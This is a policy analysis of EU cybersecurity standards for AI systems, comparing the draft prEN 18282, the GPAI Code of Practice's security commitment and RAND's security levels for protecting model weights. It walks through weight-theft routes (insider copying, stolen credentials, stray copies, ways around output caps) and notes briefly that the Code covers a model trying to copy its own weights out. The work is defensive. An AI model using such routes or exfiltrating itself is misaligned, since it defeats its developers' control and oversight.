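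Specialists outside the committee have reviewed the draft, but their comments are hard to find. OWASP credits 17 contributors, including people from OpenAI, UBS and BNP Paribas, with reviewing the AI Act standard in summer 2026, but does not publish their comments. The consultation page of the British standards body BSI, *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, shows no comments, although people could also send them by email.

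On the public evidence, a vendor that follows the draft will have to do some real testing but will probably decide for itself which results are good enough. This is a tolerable start for recruitment software, because outsiders can buy the tool and test it themselves, but it would be much less useful for a system that outsiders can't obtain.

### What the exclusion of ordinary security leaves out

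There is a reasonable case for leaving conventional cybersecurity out of the draft. ENISA recommends treating AI security as an addition to an organisation's existing ICT security, and JTC 21 has little reason to rewrite decades of guidance on passwords and patches. A narrower standard should also be quicker to finish.

A single attack can involve both kinds of security. Instead of bribing the data broker, the college could buy a stolen password, log in to the vendor's cloud storage and add its 300 CVs after the vendor has checked the data. This would still be data poisoning, which Clause 10 covers, but the obvious safeguard is a second login step, such as a code from a phone, which is conventional security. One auditor might count the missing login step as a failure to prevent poisoning, while another might consider it outside the standard. A note in the draft adds to the confusion by including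 weaknesses in the "supporting infrastructure" among the sources of cybersecurity risk for AI systems.

The Commission has also changed its request. The project proposal quotes an earlier version, in which the standard was to address attacks on an AI system's digital assets or "the underlying ICT infrastructure". The 2025 version dropped those words and refers to Article 15(5) instead. This makes the exclusion easier to defend, although Article 15(5) isn't limited to AI-specific vulnerabilities.

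The instruction to take due account of the Cyber Resilience Act is a reason for the standard to cover conventional security, because that law's essential requirements are largely about it. For example, they include protecting a product against unauthorised access and supplying security updates. The drafters could argue that they took account of these requirements by leaving them to the standards under that law, which avoids duplication. But this argument is weak for a CV tool that employers use only through a website, since the Cyber Resilience Act may not apply to it. At a minimum, Annex ZA should show the exclusion, since the request requires drafters to list there any relevant legal requirements that the standard doesn't cover.

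The exclusion matters most for the theft of model weights. A competitor could use the CV vendor's stolen weights to offer the same service, and the weights may also reveal information about the people whose CVs were used in training. The vendor can make model extraction harder by limiting how many CVs each customer may submit per hour, a type of safeguard that EN 304 223 also includes.

Copying the file that contains a model's weights is much easier than model extraction for anyone who can reach the file. A contractor with access to the vendor's cloud storage could do it quickly. An outsider could get in through an unpatched server or trick an employee into revealing a password. Neither needs to know anything about machine learning, and both get an exact copy instead of an imitation. A vendor with excellent defences against model extraction could still lose its weights this way.

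The draft is inconsistent about whether it covers such thefts. Its definition of model theft includes copying a model "through direct access" and classifies model theft as a confidentiality attack. But a note in the draft ties confidentiality attacks to a system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces, which doesn't fit a contractor who copies a file. A cautious vendor would protect the file anyway, but one doing the minimum could rely on the note and on the general exclusion of conventional security.

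Working Group 5 could fix this without covering all of conventional security. It could amend the sub-clauses on confidentiality attacks to require the vendor to record who can copy the weights, keep that group small and test whether unauthorised copying triggers an alarm. An auditor could check all three, for example by asking an employee without permission to try to copy the weights.

ETSI took the broader approach in EN 304 223, which combines established cybersecurity practice with measures against AI-specific risks. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes the standard's 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to the end of a system's life. EN 304 223 brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The CV vendor could still apply it alongside prEN 18282 to cover its servers and staff accounts, but it would have to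 document some measures twice.

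## Showing that a general-purpose model is secure while no standard exists

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk don't even have a draft standard like prEN 18282 to work from. For now, they can either follow the Code of Practice or convince the Commission by other means that their security is adequate.

### The two routes

The newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories to the Code in February 2026, including several of the largest providers, such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the law firm AKD expects signing to bring less administrative work and more legal certainty than the other route. This is plausible because signatories know in advance which topics the AI Office will examine.

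The main burden is reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), an online copy of the final text, sets out the Model Report that a signatory must send the AI Office when it releases a model. The report describes the attackers the provider is guarding against, all its security measures, and how those measures are supposed to stop the attackers. The provider can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

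A provider that doesn't sign the Code of Practice has more freedom in how it shows that its model is secure. It might send the AI Office an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, penetration test results and a description of how it stores the model's weights, and leave out anything that doesn't suit its business. But it has to persuade the Office that this is the right evidence before they can discuss whether it is good enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that other methods are allowed, but there is no template for them.

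The routes may be more similar in practice than they appear, because signatories can replace most of the security measures listed in the Code with alternatives that achieve the same objective.

Neither route brings a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" and described the Code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard. A signatory that follows the Code in full may therefore still have to show that its model is secure if the AI Office has doubts.

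### The provider chooses its attackers

Commitment 6 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out the security duty. It repeats the wording of Article 55(1)(d) and links the duty to the risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft.

Under Measure 6.1, the provider defines a security goal that specifies the attackers its measures are meant to stop. The attackers must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the provider expects. The provider must consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later.

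This goal sets no threshold for the attacker's strength. The Code doesn't specify whether an outsider who doesn't work for a state could be a student or a ransomware gang with €10 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service counts only if the provider expects one to attack. Since the measures have to meet the goal, a provider that names weaker attackers has less to do.

The AI Office could object to a goal that is too modest. A company with one of the world's best models would struggle to explain why it doesn't expect spies to target it, and the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognises in a recital that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. But the text sets no minimum level, so the Office would have to argue over what "expected" means.

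Commitment 6 also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. The exemption could be hard to apply, though, to a model that is worse than a free one at most tasks but better at finding software flaws, because the Code doesn't explain how to compare the two. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption.

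### What the appendix requires

Measure 6.2 requires the provider to implement appropriate measures to meet its goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix lists 25 objectives in five parts. It pairs each objective with at least one practice, but only two objectives come with a numerical value.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Examples of named practices | Measurable threshold | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
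| 4.1 Network and access | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, separate guest networks | None | How quickly to install software updates |
| 4.2 Unreleased weights | A register of every device that stores weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device | Encryption with at least 256-bit security | When to use hardware that protects the weights while the model runs |
| 4.3 Interfaces to the weights | Explicit authorisation, security review of software, limits on output | A check of authorisations at least every six months | How many people may have access, and how much data may leave |
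| 4.4 Insiders | Background checks, training, sandboxes around models, checks for tampering with training data | None | How thorough the checks should be |
| 4.5 Assurance | Red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws, intrusion detection, integrity tests of staff | None | How often to test, and when to bring in outsiders |

Most of the appendix consists of named practices, which is better than a list of aims. An auditor can check whether a provider has a register of its weights or runs intrusion detection on all its networks and devices, as the Code requires. But for practices that are a matter of degree, the auditor can't tell from the Code whether the provider does enough.

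Encryption and the six-monthly check don't help much in showing that a model is secure. Strong encryption is standard practice, and it protects the weights only in storage and in transit, because a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. The six-monthly check covers who has permission to access the weights, but a provider could review its list twice a year and leave 300 engineers on it each time.

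A provider can truthfully report that it limits output without saying what the limit is, but the size of the limit determines how long an attacker would need to copy a model's weights. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and an attacker has taken over a program that can read them. If the provider lets 10 gigabytes a day leave through that program, copying the weights takes 100 days. If the limit is 100 megabytes a day, it takes about 27 years.

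The right to use alternatives makes the appendix even less strict. A provider that departs from a listed practice must achieve the same objective another way and justify this in its Model Report. But eight of the 25 objectives begin with "reduction of the risk", and almost any safeguard reduces a risk a little. The provider with 300 engineers, for example, might drop the limit on how many people have direct access and log their downloads instead. Logging does reduce the risk from insiders, so the AI Office would have to argue that it doesn't reduce it enough.

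The Code's appendix covers some risks that prEN 18282 leaves out or treats vaguely, including ordinary network security, physical access to data centres and staff who leak weights. It also covers a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. The Code addresses the theft of weights much more directly than the draft standard for high-risk systems does.

### How RAND's levels came and went

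The drafters at one point set a minimum level. Two of the three public drafts used a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that ranks the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the attackers it should withstand.

| Version | Level of security | Security reviews by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | None. The drafters asked which standards should apply | Accredited reviews, as one possible measure |
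| Second draft, December 2024 | RAND SL3, with SL4 or higher encouraged against states | Frequent reviews by an accredited third party |
| Third draft, March 2025 | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent, and SL4 where the provider foresees stronger attackers | Regular independent reviews, as an example, where necessary |
| Final text, July 2025 | The provider's own security goal | Regular independent reviews, as appropriate, if internal expertise is inadequate |

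The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was the most specific version. It described SL3 as protection against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders. It also proposed targets under which 100% of access points to the weights would have the specified controls and the security measures would cover 100% of copies. These targets measured the coverage of the protections, not their strength, but a provider could have failed them by forgetting a single copy on an old server.

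*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called for the second draft's measures to be more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive. The drafters moved in that direction in March 2025, when they made SL3 the required outcome, turned the detailed measures into examples and dropped the percentage targets.

The final text made the detailed measures requirements again, though it allows alternatives, and dropped the required outcome. RAND's report now appears only in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance that a provider might compare its measures with in the Model Report. A provider can follow the instruction to compare even if its measures fall short of SL3.

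The chairs who led the drafting didn't explain this change in their closing statement, which mentions only difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Perhaps they didn't want an official EU document to depend on a scale that a private American institute controls, or perhaps companies objected to a level they couldn't yet meet. The third draft's approach was better for outsiders because it fixed the goal and left the means flexible, so an auditor could at least assess whether the means reached the goal. When the goal is flexible, a provider can lower it until its means are sufficient.

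Two other changes received less attention. The second and third drafts also protected "associated assets", such as unpublished insights into how to train the model, whereas Appendix 4 of the final text concentrates on the weights. A rival with enough computers might find the training methods almost as useful as the weights. Both drafts also required general security practices to be in line with a harmonised cybersecurity standard, if one became available. The final text has no such requirement, only a recital that signatories may be able to rely on international standards.

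### Which promises could fail a test

The AI Office has to treat Model Reports as confidential, so outsiders depend largely on the safety frameworks and other documents that companies choose to publish. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets excerpts from leading companies' public documents beside each safety and security measure in the code's third draft. This comparison can show whether a company has written about a topic such as insider threats, but not whether its safeguards work. A company's statement may also match a measure closely without being testable.

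An example framework from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, contains some promises that an outsider could test and one that may be too vague to test. It commits a company to security that meets at least RAND's SL3 goals. An outsider with access could test this in principle, because RAND defined the level, not the company. The framework also commits the company to encrypting the model's weights, and an auditor could show that this promise was broken by finding a single unencrypted copy. But it also promises "higher security requirements for models posing greater risks". If the company decides both how risky a model is and how much higher the requirements should be, a trivial improvement would satisfy this promise.

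Small differences in wording can decide whether a promise is testable. The provider with 300 engineers could publish any of these fictional statements:

- "Only staff who need the weights can access them." This is true if the provider decides that all 300 need them.
- "We align our security with RAND SL3." This could mean that the provider meets the level or that it used RAND's report as a source of ideas. An auditor would first have to find out which.
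- "At most 20 people can copy the weights, and an unauthorised copy triggers an alarm within five minutes." An auditor could count the accounts, then ask an employee without permission to try.

The provider's lawyers are most likely to remove the third statement, because only that one could embarrass the provider. The provider might also have a security reason for not publishing the exact figures, since knowing that he has five minutes would help an attacker. It could instead give the figures to the AI Office and an independent auditor, and publish only the auditor's verdict.

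An outsider without access to the company can test very little. A researcher can check that a provider has a secure channel for reporting flaws and pays rewards for reports, both of which Appendix 4.5 includes, but can't check who can download the weights.

### What the AI Office has done so far

Since enforcement began in August, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The AI Office's requests to providers since then may have covered security, but the office has published little explaining what "adequate" security means.

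The Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, set up in February 2026 to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce discussed the Safety and Security chapter at its fourth meeting on 17 July, about two weeks before enforcement began. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* (2026), the Office discussed monitoring models after release using information on their real-world behaviour. This information is useful for spotting misuse, but would reveal little about how well a company protects its model weights.

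On 28 October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a more detailed interpretation of Commitment 8, the part of the chapter on who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a checklist. A similar report on Commitment 6 could do a lot of good with little effort. It could explain, for example, how often "frequent" red-teaming should take place and which attackers the provider of a frontier model should expect. No such report appears to be public.

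The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, mostly covers attacks that criminals and others might carry out with AI. None of its nine key actions concerns the protection of model weights or a standard for general-purpose models. On standards, the Commission promises to promote cooperation within the G7 and to review the international standards on disclosing software flaws. It also wants governments and leading developers to discuss common approaches to the security of frontier AI.

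The omission is odd because one of the plan's key actions is a blueprint for deciding which European organisations should get access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and on what security conditions. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would bypass all those conditions.

The plan could help indirectly, because the Commission intends to propose criteria for the Code's outside evaluators and to support a European centre for evaluating models from 2027. But these evaluators examine a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards against misuse work, and the Code treats security reviews separately. It requires outside evaluation of models by default and sets qualifications for the evaluators, but it calls for outside security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate and sets no qualifications for the reviewers.

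### Staying with a code or moving to a standard

The best argument for a code is that it is faster to write than a standard. The chairs finished the Code nine months after the Commission appointed them, while JTC 21's cybersecurity standard is still unfinished more than three and a half years after the first request. A code should also be quicker to revise. The chairs recommended a regular review, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Under the third draft, though, signatories would have had to sign any update, so a company could presumably refuse a stricter version.

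The Commission also has more influence over a code than over a standard. It chose the people who drafted this one, whereas its officials can only observe and comment in JTC 21. The process was also more open. The drafts were free to read, and the chairs received 427 submissions before they started, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Readers can therefore see when the RAND level disappeared, but it would be much harder to find out when a test was dropped from prEN 18282.

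The first argument for a standard is legal certainty. A signatory of the Code can spend heavily on security and still not know whether the AI Office will accept its measures. A cited standard would remove most of that uncertainty in advance, on the same terms for signatories and non-signatories.

The chairs assumed when writing the chapter that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. With so few, the AI Office can read each Model Report closely and argue about each security goal. But the chairs also cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, case-by-case judgement will become slow and probably inconsistent, and common criteria will be more valuable.

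The need for defined criteria is only a limited argument for a standard, because a code can contain them too. The Commission requires objectively verifiable criteria in its standardisation request for high-risk systems, and no comparable requirement applies to a code, but the code's second draft included such criteria anyway. They were dropped during drafting, and a standards committee would hear the same objections from the same companies, under a consensus rule that gives objectors more power.

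Improving the Code first therefore seems best. The Commission could restore a minimum level of attacker to defend against and add figures for a few measures, such as how many people may copy the weights and how fast an alarm must sound. The Model Reports should already give the AI Office some idea of which figures are realistic. A wrong figure would do limited harm, because no provider could use it to claim a presumption of conformity.

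That is not a reason to put off the standardisation request. If the Commission sent one in January 2027 and the work went as slowly as it has on prEN 18282, the standard would still be unfinished in August 2030.

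## Writing a security standard for general-purpose models that can be tested

If the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose models, the drafters will have to turn "adequate" cybersecurity into requirements that a provider can fail. They can borrow much from existing documents, but most of these lack the figures an auditor would need.

### The parts of an auditable control

Two auditors who check a control separately will reliably agree only if its text specifies six things: the asset it covers, the state the asset must be in, the evidence the provider keeps, the test the auditor runs, what counts as a pass, and any exceptions. The promise "access to weights is strictly limited" specifies at most the asset.

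The table below rewrites that promise in full. The limit of 20 people comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which is also the source of the security levels in two drafts of the Code of Practice. The other figures are fictional.

| Part | Rewritten control |
|---|---|
| Asset and scope | Every copy of the model's weights, including backups, compressed versions, checkpoints (versions saved during training) and copies held by cloud companies. A fragment counts if it contains more than 1% of the weights |
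| Required state | At most 20 people can make a copy, and two of them must approve each one |
| Evidence | A register of all copies, the current list of permissions, and a log of the past year's copying attempts that nobody can edit |
| Test method | The auditor takes the permissions directly from the access system, searches the network for unregistered copies, and has five employees without permission try to copy a decoy file |
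| Pass threshold | No more than 20 people, no unregistered copies, all five attempts blocked, and an alarm within five minutes each time |
| Exceptions | The head of security may admit one more person for up to 72 hours, at most four times a year, and must report each case to the AI Office within a week |

The standard's scope needs the most care, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. RAND names five settings where a provider has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations on other organisations' premises. A provider that guards its public service well could still lose the weights from a research cluster. Existing data centre standards don't help much here. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* includes the need to define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data in its list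 of gaps that need more work.

Without the rule for exceptions, a careful provider would fail the audit after a single emergency repair, and a careless provider could excuse every breach of the limit as an emergency.

A control can have all six parts and still do little for security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* covers 18 areas of security and begins with a control that requires a provider to document its audit policies and review them at least annually. Auditors could easily agree on whether a provider had done this, since they would only need to see the policies and the date of the last review. The requirement is reasonable, but an audit against a standard made up mostly of such controls would be easy and would show very little about whether anyone could steal the weights.

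The rewritten control also has a gap. It limits how many people can copy the weights, but programs also read them whenever the model answers a question. An attacker who takes over one of those programs could copy the weights without being one of the 20 people. The standard would need another control to limit how much data those programs can send out.

### How long a cap on outgoing data delays a thief

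Suppose a model has one trillion parameters of one byte each, so its weights occupy 1 terabyte. The provider puts the servers that hold them behind a device that limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day. An intruder with full control of the servers would need 1,000 days to copy the weights through that device, even if nobody noticed.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cap of this kind for the highest of RAND's levels. Hardware would enforce the cap so that it still holds if other defences fail. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort whose technical groups include security engineers from frontier AI companies.

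The figure of 1,000 days is too optimistic, because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. RAND points out that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per parameter, which halves the time to 500 days. In some designs, different parts of the model handle different inputs, and a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on their own, which would cut the time to 125 days. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which would leave 100 days or less. A standard should therefore base the cap on the time it takes to copy the smallest useful version of the model.

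A cited standard would also have to set one cap on total output for all users together, because otherwise a provider could pick the more generous of two figures. RAND suggests, as an example, limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes for this model. In a separate example, it mentions giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts, which would add up to 600 gigabytes a year.

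Even a well-chosen cap only slows copying through the channel it controls. It misses several other routes:

- Someone can carry the weights out on a disk. Thiergart and colleagues actually require providers to use encrypted disks for transfers too large for the cap, so the disks need their own safeguards.
- A backup in another data centre may have no cap.
- An administrator might be able to raise the limit or connect a cable that bypasses the device.
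- A competitor can train an imitation on the model's answers, which leave the servers legitimately.
- Some secrets are much smaller than the weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some of the methods that make a model better.

The cap is also impractical for a popular public service. If an average answer is 2 kilobytes, a cap of 1 gigabyte a day allows only 500,000 answers. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their approach works only if the weights are much larger than the output the system has to send out. For public services, RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output, so that users never have direct access to the weights.

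The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different servers in mind, since a limit that researchers hardly notice would shut down a chatbot. A standard could require a cap on servers used for research and storage, and a restricted interface for the public service.

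### What a sample of access permissions can prove

A standard also has to specify how much an auditor should check. Suppose a provider has granted 4,000 permissions for the systems around its model's weights. An auditor picks 59 at random, checks whether each holder still works there, needs the access and got it from the right manager, and finds no faults.

If 5% of all permissions were faulty, each one she picked would have a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance of picking 59 sound ones in a row would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 0.048. A higher share of faulty permissions would make that even less likely, so if all 59 are sound, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all permissions are faulty.

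But 5% of 4,000 is 200, and a thief needs only one faulty permission. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, the auditor would need to find 299 sound permissions in a row, and that would still allow for up to 39 faulty ones. Sampling is a sensible way to check whether a provider's routine for granting access generally works, but the auditor should check every permission for the few people who can copy the weights. RAND's limits would make this easy, since its third level allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to copy them.

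The result also depends on the auditor picking the sample herself and recognising any faults in it. For example, a permission that a bribed manager approved in the usual way would look valid to her.

Sampling permissions doesn't test routes that the provider doesn't know about. Suppose an engineer left a copy of the weights on an old server two years ago, and anyone with a shared password can open it. Nobody granted a permission for that server, so it isn't on the list of 4,000 and the auditor can't pick it, however many permissions she samples.

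Finding such a route requires a different kind of test. RAND's second level includes regular searches for stray copies, unless the provider can prevent them altogether, and its fourth includes automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. These tests can reveal an unknown route, but if they find nothing, the auditor can't turn that result into a percentage, because nobody has a complete list of possible routes to sample from.

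### RAND's five levels

RAND's report is probably the best starting point for a drafter because it links safeguards to attackers. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, collected 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. They generally assigned each safeguard to the lowest security level at which it would be needed. Each level also includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

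| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication, security updates within two weeks or, in difficult cases, a month |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, penetration tests by an accredited outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights outside an isolated network, two independent layers of security |
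| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Output limits enforced by hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in public use, eight independent layers |

Some of RAND's measures are already specific enough to test. The Code of Practice sets no deadline for installing updates, whereas RAND's SL3 gives examples of two days for critical updates on personal devices and seven days for production systems. SL3 also requires an elite, well-funded outside red team with access to the code and an employee's credentials. The system fails the test if the team breaks even one layer of security. RAND doesn't specify how much time or money the team gets, so a drafter would have to add that.

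RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The evidence is also weaker for the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND's 2026 report adapts them to training methods and other know-how. It lists 44 ways of stealing these and defines five separate levels, but RAND calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Tampering is a separate problem. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes voluntary American standards against hidden backdoors in models, with tiers that correspond to RAND's levels. A standard for Article 55 would need to address theft of weights, theft of know-how and tampering,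 since the duty is to protect the model and not only to keep its weights secret.

### Other documents a drafter could use

| Document | Version | Attackers or threats | Assets | Test methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard | Version 0.1, March 2026, with an online revision in June | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights, research, software, and the model's inputs and outputs | Attempts to get data out, with key values left open |
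| ETSI EN 304 223 | V2.1.1, December 2025 | Threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection | AI models and systems, including generative AI | Mainly in companion documents |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2022 edition | Whatever the organisation's own risk assessment identifies | Any information the organisation includes | Audits of the management system |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Still a draft in May 2026 | Attacks on AI, such as data poisoning | AI systems | None with a pass or fail, as it gives guidance |
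| NIST SP 800-53 and its AI overlays | Revision 5, updated in August 2025, when NIST also proposed the overlays | Anything from human error to foreign intelligence services | Information systems, with AI components added by the overlays | Assessment procedures in a companion volume, SP 800-53A |

NIST, the American standards institute, has the most useful format. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls with blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control requires an organisation to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test this at a frequency it defines. An overlay is a second document that fills in the blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. European drafters could do the same, filling in every blank that affects a test result so that providers couldn't choose their own values.

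The SL5 Standard is an overlay of this kind, and it describes the attacker much more precisely than the Code does, as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. But it lets the provider decide how often to run exfiltration tests and lists the bandwidth cap among its open questions. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so it is far from complete. It also relies heavily on American government specifications for secure rooms and encryption devices, which a European standard would have to replace or adapt.

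ETSI's EN 304 223 has the advantage of already being a European standard. According to IoT Insider, national standards organisations approved it by vote. Its predecessor broke the 13 principles down into 72 "trackable" principles (ETSI, 2025), which should make it fairly easy to see what a provider has covered. But ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets only a minimum for AI systems in general, which is unlikely to be enough for a model that foreign intelligence services want to steal.

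ETSI keeps much of its material on testing in separate documents. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) is an ETSI technical report, so it informs but doesn't set requirements. A companion document on assessing conformity with EN 304 223 was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI also planned more prescriptive specifications for generative AI, but on subjects such as deepfakes, copyright and confidentiality.

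ISO/IEC 27001 is a less suitable model for the technical requirements. A certificate shows that a company has a system for managing its information security, but the company decides what the system covers and which risks matter. ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to the subject, and CEN-CENELEC took prEN 18282's definition of data poisoning from its draft. It could help with terminology and attacks on the model itself, but it is guidance, so it sets no requirements that a provider could fail in an audit.

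The most promising combination seems to be to set out RAND's attackers and safeguards in NIST's format and use EN 304 223 as a minimum for everything else. The missing figures would still need to come from tests at real companies.

### Choices the drafters would face

A standard can prescribe controls, such as a hardware cap, or outcomes, such as a red team failing to copy a decoy file. The European Commission describes harmonised standards as technology-neutral and performance-based, which favours outcomes. A provider may also know a better solution than the committee. RAND argues for prescription because organisations that define their own requirements can end up with wildly different ideas of what strong security takes, which is a problem when the consequences reach far beyond the company. It also warns that too much prescription can distract a company from its own needs.

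The type of requirement in the standard should probably depend on the attacker. An outside team can imitate a criminal gang reasonably well, so at SL3 the standard could require that such a team, given eight weeks and an employee's password, fails to copy the decoy. No auditor can hire the equivalent of 1,000 state experts for several years, so for attacks by states the standard would have to prescribe features that an auditor can inspect, even though this leaves providers less freedom.

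The standard could set one security level or several. A single level is easy to understand, and a provider can't choose an easier one. But Article 55 covers both the most capable models in the world and models that only just qualify, so a single level would be either too weak for the strongest models or needlessly expensive for the others.

Several levels would work better, but only if the provider doesn't decide which one applies. RAND's levels describe what a system can withstand, not which level a given model needs. The standard could tie the level to test results, for example by requiring SL3 for every model with systemic risk and SL4 for any model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. Annex ZA should then state that meeting SL3 gives no presumption of conformity for a model that needs SL4.

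The drafters would also have to plan for change, because RAND expects its recommendations on AI-specific defences to change rapidly. The Commission has to cite each new edition of a harmonised standard, so a committee that revised the text every year might spend most of its time on procedure. The standard also couldn't refer to an outside list with monthly updates, because whoever kept the list could change the standard's legal effect without a new citation.

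Formulas would help more than fixed numbers. If the standard required that copying the smallest useful version of a model take at least ten years, the cap on data transfer would fall automatically when someone found a better way to compress models, with no change to the wording. Attack tests could also require the red team to use methods published up to a month before the test. A technical specification can be published before the full standard. ETSI published the specification that preceded EN 304 223 in April 2025 and the European standard only eight months later, in December.

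More frequent testing can make up for some of the delay in revising the standard. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) reports that ETSI has published a framework for continuous auditing, intended particularly for AI systems that change over time. A provider could run weekly tests of the alarms that protect its model weights and give the auditor all the results, including failures.

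Deciding what to keep secret is the hardest of these choices, because attackers can learn from a public standard what defences to expect. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly disclose everything about their defences. At SL3, it suggests hiding fake copies of the weights as traps and telling very few employees about them. A restricted annex could describe such measures in detail for providers and auditors only.

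But a restricted annex would make it harder for researchers and insurers to judge what conformity means. It might not stay restricted either, since the Commission's 2025 request notes that the public may ask for access to harmonised standards. An exception for public security might apply, but a court could disagree. It seems better to publish the requirement and keep the provider's solution confidential, since a defence that becomes useless once the requirement is published was probably weak already. The public text could require at least ten traps and an alarm within five minutes, while only the auditor would see where the traps were.

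### When accepted good practice is not enough

In its request for high-risk systems, the Commission requires standards to take into account the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which it defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This is sensible for the CV tool, since a small vendor shouldn't have to use a defence that exists only in a laboratory. But for the most capable models, the same definition could lead to a standard whose required defences are too weak to stop attackers.

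RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". One of the report's co-authors has since called for a national effort to achieve it (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a technical roadmap that the task force is still developing. If nobody has yet achieved SL5, companies can hardly have accepted it as good practice.

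But SL5 is a collection of measures, and some of them are much more mature than others.

| Measure | Where it stands | Accepted good practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval, guarded rooms and isolated networks | Long established for government secrets | Probably |
| A hardware cap on outgoing data | Technically simple, but experts disagree about its costs and benefits | Arguable |
| AI chips that protect the weights from a hacked host computer and from physical attack | Partly available. Some protections in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues | Not yet |
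| Reliable detection of poisoned data | An open research problem | No |

The definition therefore excludes less than it appears to. It refers to good practice "in technology", so a drafter could point to decades of experience protecting military secrets even if no AI company worked that way. Drafters also only have to take the state of the art into account, which doesn't forbid them to go further. But providers could reasonably reply that the request mentions the state of the art "on AI", and that a measure isn't accepted in AI if no AI company uses it. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so their own choices could largely determine what counts as accepted.

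A request for general-purpose models would have to differ in any case, because the current one covers only the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission would also have more freedom in defining the state of the art, because the current request bases its reference to that term on Article 8 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, while Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

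The Commission could use that freedom to ask for measures shown to work under realistic conditions in any sector, even if AI companies don't yet use them. EU law on industrial pollution takes a similar approach with "best available techniques", which a factory may have to adopt even if most of its competitors haven't. The request should also name the attackers the standard has to address and include ordinary network and building security, which prEN 18282 leaves out. Otherwise, the drafters would have to settle both matters by consensus with the companies concerned.

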